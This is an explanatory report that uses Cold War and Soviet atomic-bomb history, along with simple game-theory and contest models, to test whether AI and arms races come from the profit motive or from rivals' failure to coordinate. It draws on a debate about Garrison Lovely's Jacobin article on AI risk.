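# Arms and technology races among non-capitalist states, and what they show about the profit motive

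## The question and the terms it uses

The Soviet Union had abolished most private industry by the early 1930s. It nonetheless competed with the United States over nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and space rockets from 1945 to 1991. China, also ruled by a communist party, tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and came to treat the Soviet Union as an enemy. These contests, along with older ones between pre-capitalist states, are the main historical evidence on whether dangerous races come from firms chasing profit or would arise between rivals of any kind.

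Writers on artificial intelligence have revived the question. In early 2024 the American socialist magazine Jacobin ran a cover story called "Can Humanity Survive AI?" by the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely. In a newsletter post, *My Cover Story in Jacobin* (2024), he wrote that he had spent five months on the economic forces behind AI and the debates about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. He saw a conflict, which he summed up as "capitalism versus humanity", between very large companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable and civil society groups trying to make it reflect values that often clash with profit.

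Lovely also posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, where Erich Grunewald objected to it. Grunewald has worked for the research organization Rethink Priorities but posts on his own behalf. He agreed that haste makes AI harder to make safe and that competition under capitalism is one cause of the haste. But he denied that the problem is unique to capitalism or that another system would do much better. He noted that the Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, missiles, military aircraft and spacecraft. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. He added that it did not seem to handle the technology more safely, citing Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in 1979, and Chernobyl,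 where a reactor exploded in 1986.

Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. A share of GDP does not measure the volume of research, and the American economy was much larger than the Soviet one. Chernobyl was a civilian power station, so it is evidence about Soviet safety practice in general more than about racing. The weapons are the strongest evidence, because nobody disputes that the Soviet state built them without private arms firms. But a list of weapons does not explain why the state wanted them. If Soviet leaders armed only because a capitalist rival threatened them, capitalism is still indirectly part of the cause.

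A second commenter argued that we should expect AI to progress faster under capitalism, because capitalist institutions let people own physical capital and keep the income from it. AI progress depends heavily on one kind of physical capital, the computers that companies use to train models and run them for customers. Microsoft, Meta and Google were buying these computers in bulk because they expected to profit from owning them. A central planner could in theory also decide to spend 20% of GDP on computers, but the officials involved would have little incentive to do so, since they would gain little beyond what the whole population gained. The commenter mostly counted faster progress in capitalism's favour, but added that anyone who thinks rapid progress is bad can treat the argument as a reason to restrain capitalist institutions.

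Grunewald agreed that capitalism probably advances AI faster, but he did not think the difference was large enough to make the economic system a useful frame for thinking about existential risk, or a useful place to intervene. Neither of them estimated the size of the difference, although by this point it was most of what they still disagreed about. The argument about weak incentives also fits some Soviet behaviour badly. Soviet officials put heavy resources into missiles even though they owned no shares in the factories that made them. At least for weapons, fear of an enemy, prestige and promotion can motivate officials as effectively as dividends motivate investors. It is less clear whether they would do so for a technology whose main attraction is cheaper labour.

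Lovely partly conceded the point when the philosopher David Chalmers told him in an interview that socialist societies, too, would feel strong pressure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Lovely said that his article described the world as it is and made few claims about how a different system would behave. Still, he found it interesting that the leading AI labs are all corporations. A firm in a market economy pursues profit, and AGI could bring large profits by cutting labour costs. A government has to balance growth and military advantage against stability, popular support and its standing abroad, and AGI might increase growth and military advantage but reduce stability and support. He also argued that if the risk of extinction is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it, governments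 are more likely to pay to reduce it, and firms are more likely to pass it on to everybody else.

The labs' corporate status fits either view, because we would expect corporations to lead most new industries in a world where most rich economies are capitalist. The argument about balanced aims is better because it gives a mechanism. It also predicts that governments will race less eagerly than firms and take more care, which we can check against history. Soviet leaders raced even though they had many aims to balance.

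Other readers looked for a middle position. One preferred "unfettered capitalism versus humanity", or even "optimisation versus humanity", because in that reader's view capitalism is a good servant and a bad master. Lovely has since written a book, *Obsolete*, whose subtitle describes a trillion-dollar race by the AI industry to replace human beings. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* reviewed the book in September 2026, so people on the left are still discussing the subject.

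### Two explanations of a race

The exchange involves two explanations of why dangerous races happen. One, the profit explanation, is that firms competing for profit in a capitalist economy cause them. It descends from the classical Marxist view that relations between states within a capitalist world economy cause war. Gowans summarizes this view in *The War in Ukraine Didn't Split the Left*, drawing on the Bolsheviks Bukharin and Preobrazhensky, whose account starts from producers trying to entice away each other's customers. People who are not Marxists, and even people who favor markets, can hold a version of the profit explanation. In the thread under *Capitalism and the Very Long Term* (2025), a contributor who was "generally pretty pro-market" traced the problems of AI safety, farmed animals and some of global health to the same bad economic incentives.

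The coordination explanation is the claim that races arise whenever rivals cannot bind each other to restraint, whatever those rivals want. In debates about AI, people often call this "Moloch", after the god in the Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. As a toy example, suppose two states can each build a new weapon or hold back. The invented numbers below show how much one of the states values each outcome, with higher numbers being better.

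| Outcome | Value to a state that wants superiority | Value to a state that wants only safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | 1 | 1 |

Two states that both want superiority can face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, building might be worth 4 to a state and holding back 3. If the rival builds, building might be worth 2 and holding back 1. Building is the better choice either way, so both build and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. A treaty would help both, but each would do best by breaking it while the other kept it, so the treaty needs some means of enforcement.

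Two states that want only safety are in a more hopeful position, since each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but neither can be sure that the other will. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is above one half, so a state that thinks its rival will probably build will build too. A rival that sees this has reason to lower its own estimate, and both may arm although neither wanted to.

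Nothing in the table depends on who owns the factories, which is central to the coordination explanation. But profit can change the numbers in the table. Suppose that whoever decides also earns a private gain *g* from building, whatever the rival does. The cautious state now holds back only when *p* is above (1 + *g*)/2. With a gain of 0.5, it must be more than 75% confident in its rival, and with a gain of 1 or more, no degree of trust is enough. Both explanations can therefore be partly right, because profit might be unnecessary for a race and still make one harder to stop. On that reading, Grunewald and Lovely disagree less than their slogans suggest.

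People who write about AI risk disagree about how much capitalism is to blame for race dynamics. Some hold that race dynamics would not apply without it. Others put much of the blame on capital but guess that a Soviet or Chinese system would do no better, and suspect that the quality of a country's government and culture matters more than its form of ownership.

### Terms for states and their weapons

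An arms race is a build-up in which two or more rivals each add weapons because the others are doing so or may be. A state that arms to conquer a weak neighbour, or to keep its own generals content, is therefore not in an arms race. A state can also race against a weapon that does not exist, if it believes that the other side is working on one.

The security dilemma is a narrower term for a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. The cautious states in the right-hand column of the table are in this situation. It arises most easily where outsiders cannot tell defence from attack. For example, a missile meant to deter an invasion looks much like a missile meant to prepare one when seen from across the border. An arms race can grow out of a security dilemma or out of ambition, as with the states in the middle column. The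 difference matters because inspections and reassurance can help two frightened states much more than two ambitious ones.

In a command economy, a central authority decides most investment and output instead of leaving them to market prices. In the Soviet Union, the State Planning Committee (Gosplan) drew up targets, and ministries passed them to factories along with allotments of materials. Soviet factories recorded profits, but no shareholder could collect them, and no investor could move money from tractors to rockets in search of a higher return. Officials decided whether rocket production got more steel.

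A socialist state is one that is ruled by a communist party and owns most of the means of production, meaning the factories, mines, land and equipment used to produce goods. This report uses the term as a label and takes no position on whether such a state was really socialist.

### The Cold War, 1945–1991

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its allies, that followed their joint victory over Germany in 1945. In August of that year the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a few months after the United States, Canada and ten European states had founded NATO. The Korean War of 1950–53 drove up military spending, and both powers tested thermonuclear weapons, the Americans in 1952 and the Soviets in 1953. In 1957 a Soviet rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite,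 into orbit. Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two sides close to nuclear war in 1962, and a year later they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. In 1969 American astronauts landed on the moon, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border. In 1972 the two superpowers signed their first agreements limiting long-range missiles and missile defences, along with an international convention against biological weapons. Relations worsened again after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in 1983 President Reagan announced a planned missile shield that the press named Star Wars. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty to scrap all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

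### Who counts as non-capitalist

Grunewald's objection assumes that the Soviet Union was socialist, which many Marxists deny. Marx's followers looked forward to a society without classes or money, and the Soviet Union had both. Soviet Marxist-Leninists used the phrase "actually existing socialism" to defend their system against people who had a different model in mind. Some critics on the left went further and held that the Soviet Union was capitalist, with the state in the role of the firm. If they are right, the Soviet case is not a counterexample. Others replied that a socialist state can have reactionary policies, including a militarized foreign policy, and still be socialist.

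The dates are also open to argument. Gowans (2012), in *Do Publicly Owned, Planned Economies Work?*, a defence of the Soviet record, counts the Soviet economy as publicly owned and planned from 1928 to 1989. That leaves out the first decade after the 1917 revolution, when the government for a time tolerated private trade, and the last two years of the Soviet state. The choice of dates makes little difference for the arms race, because everything from the first work on the atomic bomb to the treaty of 1987 falls within the narrower period.

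Lovely has described socialism as a system that aims to empower the working class to build an alternative to capitalism, and has said that almost no socialists he knows want a Soviet-style command economy. His examples include worker cooperatives, seats for employees on company boards, and public banks. Soviet missiles are poor evidence against any of these, but much better evidence on the narrower question of whether a race needs firms that compete for profit. For that question, it matters little whether the Soviet Union deserved to be called socialist, because either way no private owner stood to gain from the weapons.

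Whether China counts as non-capitalist depends on the year. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it had a command economy and almost no private industry. Today the same party governs an economy with a large private sector, including many of the companies that develop AI. Grunewald saw Chinese AI as driven largely by state priorities such as security, control and growth, with the state directing or supplying part of the investment. Lovely had come across claims that the party cares less about AGI than about narrower tools such as facial recognition, though he said he had not yet looked into them deeply. Because present-day China has both a communist government and profit-seeking firms, its AI industry alone cannot show whether the government or the pursuit of profit is driving development.

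## What the profit explanation claims and how a counterexample tests it

Someone who blames capitalism for dangerous races could mean at least four different things:

1. Necessity: without market competition there would be no dangerous races.
2. Sufficiency: market competition is enough by itself to produce dangerous races.
3. Acceleration: market competition makes dangerous races faster or more frequent than they would otherwise be.
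4. Main cause of one race: market competition is the main cause of a particular race, such as the one in AI.

Early socialist writing on war often moves, without saying so, from the claim that capitalism is sufficient to cause war to the claim that it is necessary. In August 1907 the Second International, a federation of socialist parties, held a congress in Germany. Its resolution on militarism, reprinted in *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*, called wars "essential to capitalism" and predicted that they would not cease until capitalism did. Read literally, this is mainly a claim about sufficiency, because it leaves open whether wars would continue afterwards. But the delegates clearly expected them to stop, since they described the working class as opposed to war by nature. They also hedged, saying that wars between capitalist states came from competition for markets only "as a rule"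 and might end if the sacrifice of men and money drove nations to abandon "this system", which could mean either capitalism or the military system.

In his *Motion on militarism and war*, proposed to the same congress, the French Marxist Jules Guesde (1907) more bluntly called militarism the "natural and unavoidable result" of capitalism. He concluded that concentrating on militarism would draw workers away from their real aim of taking political power. That advice assumes that capitalism is necessary for militarism as well as sufficient for it. If socialist states would also arm against each other, taking power would not end militarism.

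Vladimir Lenin, who helped to amend the Stuttgart resolution, made the sufficiency claim in its strongest form when he wrote that imperialist wars were "absolutely inevitable" for as long as private property in the means of production existed. But he did not think that imperialism needed capitalism. Socialist Worker's *Imperialism*, an article about his book on the subject, quotes him as granting that Rome practised imperialism with an economy founded on slavery. He added that general arguments about imperialism end in banalities when they ignore the differences between economic systems. His warning also applies to the coordination explanation, which may not tell us much about Rome, the Soviet Union or a software company if it fits all three equally well.

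### What evidence bears on each claim

A Soviet race can refute only the claim that races require a profit motive. One lifelong non-smoker with lung cancer disproves the claim that only smokers get the disease, but is no evidence that smoking is harmless. Similarly, a race without private firms would show that races can have other causes, but not how often profit causes them or how much worse it makes them.

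To test sufficiency, we would look for capitalist rivals that could have raced and did not. Britain and France are one candidate, because both have market economies, private arms firms and nuclear weapons, and neither has built up its nuclear forces against the other. A defender of Lenin could say that a common Soviet enemy kept them allied, but they have not started racing in the decades since the Soviet Union collapsed. The defender could also say that Lenin was describing the capitalist world as a whole and not each pair of states in it. That may be right, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

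The acceleration claim is about rates, so testing it ideally means comparing how quickly different economic systems developed similar technologies under similar threats, and how much they spent. To compare how often races occur, we would also need to count the rivalries that could have become races but did not. Few socialist states had the industry to compete in advanced weapons, so any such count will be rough. Grunewald accepted a version of the acceleration claim for AI, which is compatible with the history of Soviet missiles.

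The best evidence for a claim about one particular race comes from inside that race: who decided to go faster, what they hoped for or feared, and whether they would have decided differently with no prospect of profit. According to Jacobin's review, Lovely's book treats the threat of human obsolescence as a problem of political economy and points out that AI companies have been candid about wanting to do away with human labour. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the motives of people who are racing, but it does not show that rivals with other motives would go more slowly. Soviet history cannot settle that either, though it does undercut the argument that profit must be driving the AI race because nothing else drives races.

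### A model of a contest

A simple model helps show how an economic system could affect a race without being the only possible cause of one. The American economist Gordon Tullock introduced it in 1980. Sorokin and Matros (2026) quote him in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* as intending it for court trials and "any other two-party conflict". Economists now use it for lobbying, elections and research races.

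Each rival chooses how much effort to put into winning a prize worth *P*. Rival 1 exerts effort z₁, and each unit of effort costs it c₁. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, as though effort bought tickets in a lottery. With two rivals, the average payoff to rival 1 is therefore

P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁.

Rival 1 should add effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. Differentiating the payoff with respect to z₁ gives the condition for rival 1, and the same step gives the condition for rival 2:

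P·z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁ and P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂.

Dividing one condition by the other gives c₁z₁ = c₂z₂, which means that both rivals spend the same amount even if one gets more effort for its money. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, derive this equality for a wider family of contests. Replacing z₂ with c₁z₁/c₂ in the condition for rival 1 then gives

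z₁ = P·c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

The formula for z₂ is the same, but with c₁ in the numerator. These efforts are an equilibrium because neither rival can do better by changing only its own effort.

Suppose the prize is 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. Each side then exerts 100·1/2², or 25 units, so the total is 50. Each has an even chance of winning and ends up with 50 − 25 = 25 on average. If both had made no effort and tossed a coin for the prize, each would have had the same chance of winning and averaged 50.

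*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general solution for more than two rivals. If all *n* rivals find it worthwhile to take part, the solution implies that their total effort is P(n − 1) divided by the sum of their unit costs. With P = 100, four identical rivals with unit costs of 1 therefore exert a total effort of 100·3/4 = 75. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for real states or firms.

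| Contest | Effort by each rival | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, prize 100, unit costs of 1 | 25 and 25 | 50 |
| Four rivals, prize 100, unit costs of 1 | 18.75 each | 75 |
| Two rivals, prize 100, unit costs of 0.5 and 1 | 44.4 and 22.2 | about 67 |
| Two rivals, prize 200, unit costs of 1 | 50 and 50 | 100 |

In the contest with unequal costs, the rival with lower costs wins two times out of three. The other cuts its effort slightly, from 25 to about 22, but total effort still rises by a third. So a fall in one side's costs can be enough to make a race considerably more intense.

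### What an economic system can change

The prize in the model can be anything the rivals value, which may be profit for a firm and prestige or security for a state. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states treat power as a means and run risks if they have too much or too little of it. If he is right, a state has some reason to stop arming that a firm seeking more profit lacks. But fear of losing a war can lead a state to value security very highly, and the model does not require profit to be worth more than survival.

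An economic system can also change the cost of effort to the people who decide on it. A company has to persuade investors to pay for engineers and equipment, whereas a planner can order them into a weapons factory. An organization that expects the state to cover its losses also bears little of the cost. Society still gives up the resources in either case, but behaviour in the model depends on the cost to whoever makes the choice.

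The number of rivals may also depend on the economic system, since markets usually let new firms enter and a government can refuse to allow it. Suppose that a change of system cut the number of rivals from four to two but also raised the prize from 100 to 150, because governments now saw national security at stake. Total effort would be 150/2 = 75, the same as with four rivals. We therefore can't tell from the model alone which economic system will race harder, and the acceleration claim needs evidence about actual prizes, costs and rivals.

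Adding rivals to a contest can raise or lower total effort. In *Crowding-out in Productive and Redistributive Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2006) studied contests in which each player first decides whether to enter, which requires a minimum investment. When extra effort brings only weak returns, everyone enters, and total effort rises with the number of players. When the returns are strong, players expect a hard fight and sometimes stay out, so adding players can reduce the expected total effort.

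Some rivals can stay out of a race more easily than others. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* describes both AI companies and governments as players of whom "none can afford to stop". This is only loosely true of companies. A company that leaves a market may lose customers and staff, but it can sell its equipment or go into another business. A state that drops out of an arms race still has the same neighbours and may lose its independence. On this point, the model gives some reason to expect states to be less willing than firms to stop racing.

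### Limits of the model

Tullock's formula comes close to assuming that rivals race, so it can't prove that they must. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that peace can never be an equilibrium in this model. If neither side makes any effort, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize, and either can raise its chance to 100% with the smallest possible effort. Real rivals sometimes leave each other alone, and a small effort rarely wins everything.

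Hirshleifer's alternative makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, so a side that does nothing still has some chance. In one of his examples, the prize is 100 and a unit of effort costs 1. If both sides are idle, the first unit of effort would return only its cost, so neither gains by starting and each gets 50 on average. If only the prize changes, rising to 120, the first unit returns about 1.2 and peace breaks down. The extra 20 could be profit for an arms manufacturer or prestige for a party leader. If it were profit, then profit would be necessary for the race in that case, even though another motive of the same size would have had the same effect.

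Sorokin and Matros point to another assumption in Tullock's contest, that when the side that is ahead works harder, the next unit of effort by the side behind always achieves less. Research often works differently. If knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering or people changing jobs, the leader's work can make its rival's work more productive. Patents and secrecy affect how far knowledge spreads, and they are another way an economic system could matter.

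The model also has both rivals choose only once, whereas an arms race is a series of moves and responses over years. It doesn't distinguish effort from danger either, although a reckless programme can take as much effort as a careful one. Models of AI safety races address this by adding a choice between speed and caution.

### Why the Soviet case is not independent of capitalism

The main difficulty in using the Soviet Union as a counterexample is that its chief rival was capitalist. In the contest model, each side's best effort depends on what the other side does. With a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1, the best reply to an effort of 25 is 25. The best reply to an effort of 4 is 16, and against a rival that does nothing, even a tiny effort is enough to win. So we cannot infer from how heavily Soviet leaders armed against the United States how heavily they would have armed if it had not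 existed.

It also means that, for the question of whether Soviet arming was a response to capitalism, the weapons on Grunewald's list are closer to one case than to several, because the same government developed them all during a rivalry with the same opponent. American arming is not clean evidence for the profit explanation either. The United States bought many of its weapons from private firms, but its government was also responding to a rival that had no private firms.

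How much this weakens the counterexample depends on what someone thinks a race requires. The Soviet case refutes the claim that every state in a race must have firms competing for profit, even if Soviet leaders were only responding to a threat. A country therefore cannot count on leaving a race by abolishing its own private firms. A more cautious Marxist could claim only that at least one of the rivals must be capitalist, which fits the Soviet-American race.

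The broadest version of the profit explanation requires capitalism to exist somewhere in the world economy. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein treated capitalism as a single economy that spans many states. He argued, in a passage quoted in the political scientist John Ruggie's article *Continuity and Transformation*, that capitalism had flourished precisely because its world economy contained many political systems rather than one. On this view, rivalry between states is part of how capitalism works, and a socialist state that trades and competes with the others is still inside it. Ruggie's article calls Waltz's theory a mirror image of this position. Waltz thought that states would compete simply because no authority stood above them, whatever their economies were like. Either theory would lead us to expect a Soviet-American race, so such a race gives us little help in choosing between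 them.

The Soviet Union and China became enemies in the 1960s, when neither had a market economy, so their rivalry is a good test of the claim that an arms race needs at least one capitalist side. The test is imperfect because both also feared the United States, so the most useful evidence would be forces that each clearly intended to use against the other. Soviet design bureaus, the state organizations that developed rockets and aircraft, also competed with each other without a capitalist participant, although the American moon programme put pressure on all of them.

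Rivalries from before capitalism are a better test of Wallerstein's version, because there was no capitalist world economy at the time. However, the records are thinner, and the weapons were much less destructive. These rivalries could show that states raced without capitalism, but a further argument would be needed to show that states would also do so with weapons that could kill most of the people on both sides.

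If Soviet leaders armed only in response to the Americans, they should have eased off when the Americans did. But the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union kept developing them in secret after both countries had signed the 1972 convention banning them. Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating. If so, they were still responding to a capitalist rival, but to a programme it had given up. Similarly, if a capitalist rival left Soviet leaders no choice but to race, Gorbachev should not have been able to slow down, as he did, while the United States was still capitalist.

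## A race without a market: the Soviet atomic bomb, 1942–1949

By 1941 two young physicists in Leningrad, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had estimated that an atomic bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material, whose atoms can split in an explosive chain reaction. They did not publish the estimate, because Germany invaded the Soviet Union that June and most nuclear research stopped. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who interviewed several of the bomb's designers, describes their work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). He thinks Soviet physicists were good enough to have built a bomb without help from spies, though more slowly.

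Spying helped the Soviet project. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was possible and would take two or three years, and by October a Soviet agent had passed their report to Moscow. Nobody there acted on it for about a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trap. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study by an economist who had worked in the Soviet system, Stalin was also sceptical. But after intelligence arrived about German work on a bomb, he signed a directive on 28 September 1942 to find out whether one was feasible.

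The project stayed small for the rest of the war. Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, took charge early in 1943, although he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to be useful. By April 1944 his Moscow laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. The government planned for its first uranium mine to produce 4 tons of uranium salts a year, but Kurchatov's first reactor would need about 50 tons of pure uranium. In May 1945 he and Beria asked for 400 more people.

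By then Soviet leaders had known for years that the Americans were working on a bomb, yet they had done little to match it. They were fighting for survival against Germany, and the Americans were their allies. American capitalism cannot explain why the Soviet effort suddenly grew, because the American economy was as capitalist in 1944 as in 1946. The end of the war and the proof that the bomb worked explain the timing much better.

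### The order of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order creating a Special Committee to direct all work on atomic energy and build a bomb. He signed it as chairman of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), the small group that had run the country during the war. Beria chaired the Special Committee, and its other eight members included the head of Gosplan, the minister in charge of munitions and two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa.

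A new agency, the First Main Directorate, ran the laboratories and factories. The Special Committee decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and Gosplan entered these amounts in its plans under "Special Expenditures". The Committee had its own account at the State Bank, and the Directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. No outside organization could interfere in the Directorate's work or ask about it without special permission. Beria supervised the project, and Stalin also put him in charge of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, including the stolen secrets that the project used.

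Ministries normally had to work within Gosplan's limits, but Gosplan had to meet whatever needs the bomb project's leaders stated. In the contest model, the leaders' cost of effort was very low, because other parts of the economy went without. Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense, although the war had just killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and left the European part of Russia in ruins.

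### Uranium, prisoners and a copied design

Soviet officials did not know in August 1945 where they would get enough uranium. Khariton and another physicist had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first reactor. After that, most uranium came from Eastern Europe. Shamberg reports that Eastern European mines supplied about 979 tons in 1949, while mines in Soviet Central Asia supplied about 200. Kurchatov started his experimental reactor in December 1946. A much larger reactor started in the Urals in June 1948 to make plutonium, an artificial element that can serve as a bomb's explosive.

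Prisoners did much of the building. About 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on building the plutonium complex in 1947–48. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on a uranium enrichment plant, where the builders had almost no machinery at first. Prisoners there who exceeded the daily quota by enough could have that day counted as three days of their sentence. Holloway (2004) points out in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by a veteran of the industry, that the haste also damaged workers' health and the environment.

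The best figures for the whole workforce are official Soviet ones for 1951, shortly after the first test, which Holloway cites in the interview. They total more than 600,000 people. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 searched for or mined it in the Soviet Union. More than 200,000 worked in construction and about 100,000 in laboratories and plants. The American Central Intelligence Agency's 1950 estimate was lower, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book on the project.

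| Date | People | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1945 | about 1,000 or fewer | Holloway's estimate for the whole project |
| 1950 | up to 460,000 | CIA estimate |
| 1951 | more than 600,000 | Official Soviet figures, including miners in Eastern Europe |

Neither of the later figures measures how many people worked on the first bomb alone, since by 1950 the government was also making more bombs and developing a hydrogen bomb. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* refers to "millions of prisoners", which is hard to reconcile with the official total unless those millions include everyone who passed through the camps and building sites over many years.

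The cost in money is much less clear. Shamberg gives no total, and even complete accounts would be hard to interpret, because officials set the prices and the camps supplied unpaid prisoners. The number of workers is a better guide to what the country gave up.

Kurchatov and Khariton, who by now headed the weapons laboratory, chose to copy the American plutonium bomb. They had a detailed description of it from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and refused payment for his information. Soviet scientists also had ideas for a better bomb, but they slowed their work on it to finish the copy first. The better bomb, tested in 1951, weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful. Khariton later said that they had been under pressure to build a bomb quickly, and that any other choice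 would have been irresponsible.

Estimates of the time espionage saved range from about one year to two or three. American research made Soviet research more productive, which is the kind of spillover between rivals that Sorokin and Matros describe. Because of this help, the Soviet project is a poor measure of how fast a command economy could have built a bomb by itself.

Even with this help, the project ran late. The government had set a deadline of September 1947 for experimental bombs, and in early 1948 it moved the deadline for the plutonium bomb to March 1949. The test took place on 29 August 1949, on a tower in Kazakhstan. Beria and Kurchatov reported to Stalin that the explosion was equivalent to at least 10,000 tons of TNT. Before telephoning Stalin, Beria had asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 to confirm that this one looked the same. The test shocked American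 experts, who had expected the Soviet Union to need much longer.

### What took the place of profit

A commenter on Lovely's article doubted that planners would have much personal incentive to invest heavily in AI. Stalin's government created such incentives in the bomb project with large personal rewards and punishments.

Managers gained access to scarce resources. The defence industries already received the best machinery and staff and paid the highest wages, and the bomb project could take whole factories and institutes from other ministries. Ministers whose factories made parts for the bomb had to report to the Special Committee every month.

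Two months after the test, the government made 33 leading participants Heroes of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour. Khariton, who was Jewish, also received a million roubles, a Stalin Prize, the best Soviet car, a mansion, a furnished country house, free travel for his family and free education for his children at any Soviet institution. Education was already free, but Shamberg explains that an antisemitic campaign was keeping most Jewish applicants out of the best universities, and that Jewish scientists had asked for the education privilege because it guaranteed their children a place if they passed the entrance examinations.

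Scientists and managers who failed risked prison or worse. When the uranium enrichment plant ran into trouble in 1948, Beria gave its managers and scientists three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks" if they didn't, meaning food to take to prison. According to a later story, he had a list of punishments in case the bomb test failed, and the people due to become Heroes of Socialist Labour if it succeeded would be executed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows what the scientists believed could happen to them.

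Fear did not force everyone to take part. Andrei Sakharov, later the best-known designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb. Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria and left the Special Committee. He lost his post as director of an institute but was not arrested. Many who did join thought their country needed a bomb to defend itself, and they wanted to prove what Soviet science could do. They also felt that the Americans bore the main moral responsibility, since they had built the bomb first and used it.

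It is hard to say which incentive mattered most, since they all operated at once. American physicists had built a bomb without facing prison if they failed, so fear was probably not essential for the science. Fear may have mattered more for the ministers and factory managers, who had other plans to fulfil and no special interest in physics. These incentives explain why people worked hard on the bomb after Stalin had decided to build it, but not why he decided to build it.

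### Why Stalin wanted a bomb

Historians have suggested security, bargaining power and prestige as Soviet motives for building the bomb. Shamberg emphasizes security and writes that Stalin feared American blackmail and even a nuclear attack. Holloway agrees about blackmail but does not think Stalin expected an attack soon. The Americans were sending their troops home, and Stalin knew from Fuchs that they had very few bombs. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the United States had nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

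Stalin was more worried that the Americans would use their monopoly to dictate the peace settlement. Three Soviet officials who were with him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 remembered him saying something like this when he heard about the American bomb. Holloway concludes that Stalin then had two aims, to build a bomb as fast as possible and to stop the Americans from gaining any diplomatic advantage in the meantime. He pursued the second by taking a hard line in negotiations, to show that the bomb did not frighten him. This made the western powers more afraid of him and encouraged them to form NATO, as we would expect in a security dilemma.

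Security still mattered in the longer run. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, partly because he accepted Lenin's theory that rivalry between capitalist powers leads to war. He thought these powers would fight each other again and draw in the Soviet Union. So one reason a socialist state armed was that its leader believed capitalism causes war. A Marxist could fairly say that this makes capitalism part of the cause, but the belief would have had the same effect on Stalin even if it were false.

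There is less direct evidence for prestige as a motive in 1945. The motive is clearer after the Cuban crisis of 1962, when Soviet leaders decided to match the American arsenal because they thought the United States would not otherwise treat them as equals. But prestige is hard to separate from bargaining power, since a state that others respect can usually get more from them. Bargaining power seems the best explanation of the hurry in 1945, because Stalin wanted a bomb urgently even though he did not expect a war soon.

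Stalin's government also reacted closely to American decisions. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did not act on it. When President Truman announced early in 1950 that the United States would build one, Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within a month. Beria had been busy with the atomic test, which may explain some of the delay. Still, in the letter he sent with the drafts, he gave the expected American weapon as the reason for building a Soviet one.

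### Whether the race could have been avoided

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it. He hoped both sides would then see it as a common danger. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that he shared Bohr's view when he began his book but not by the time he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, because his concern was the American monopoly. Openness at Potsdam might have made relations less hostile, though Holloway admits that Stalin might have taken it as a threat. From Hiroshima until June 1946, the two governments discussed setting up a United Nations commission on atomic energy but never what the bomb meant for their relations.

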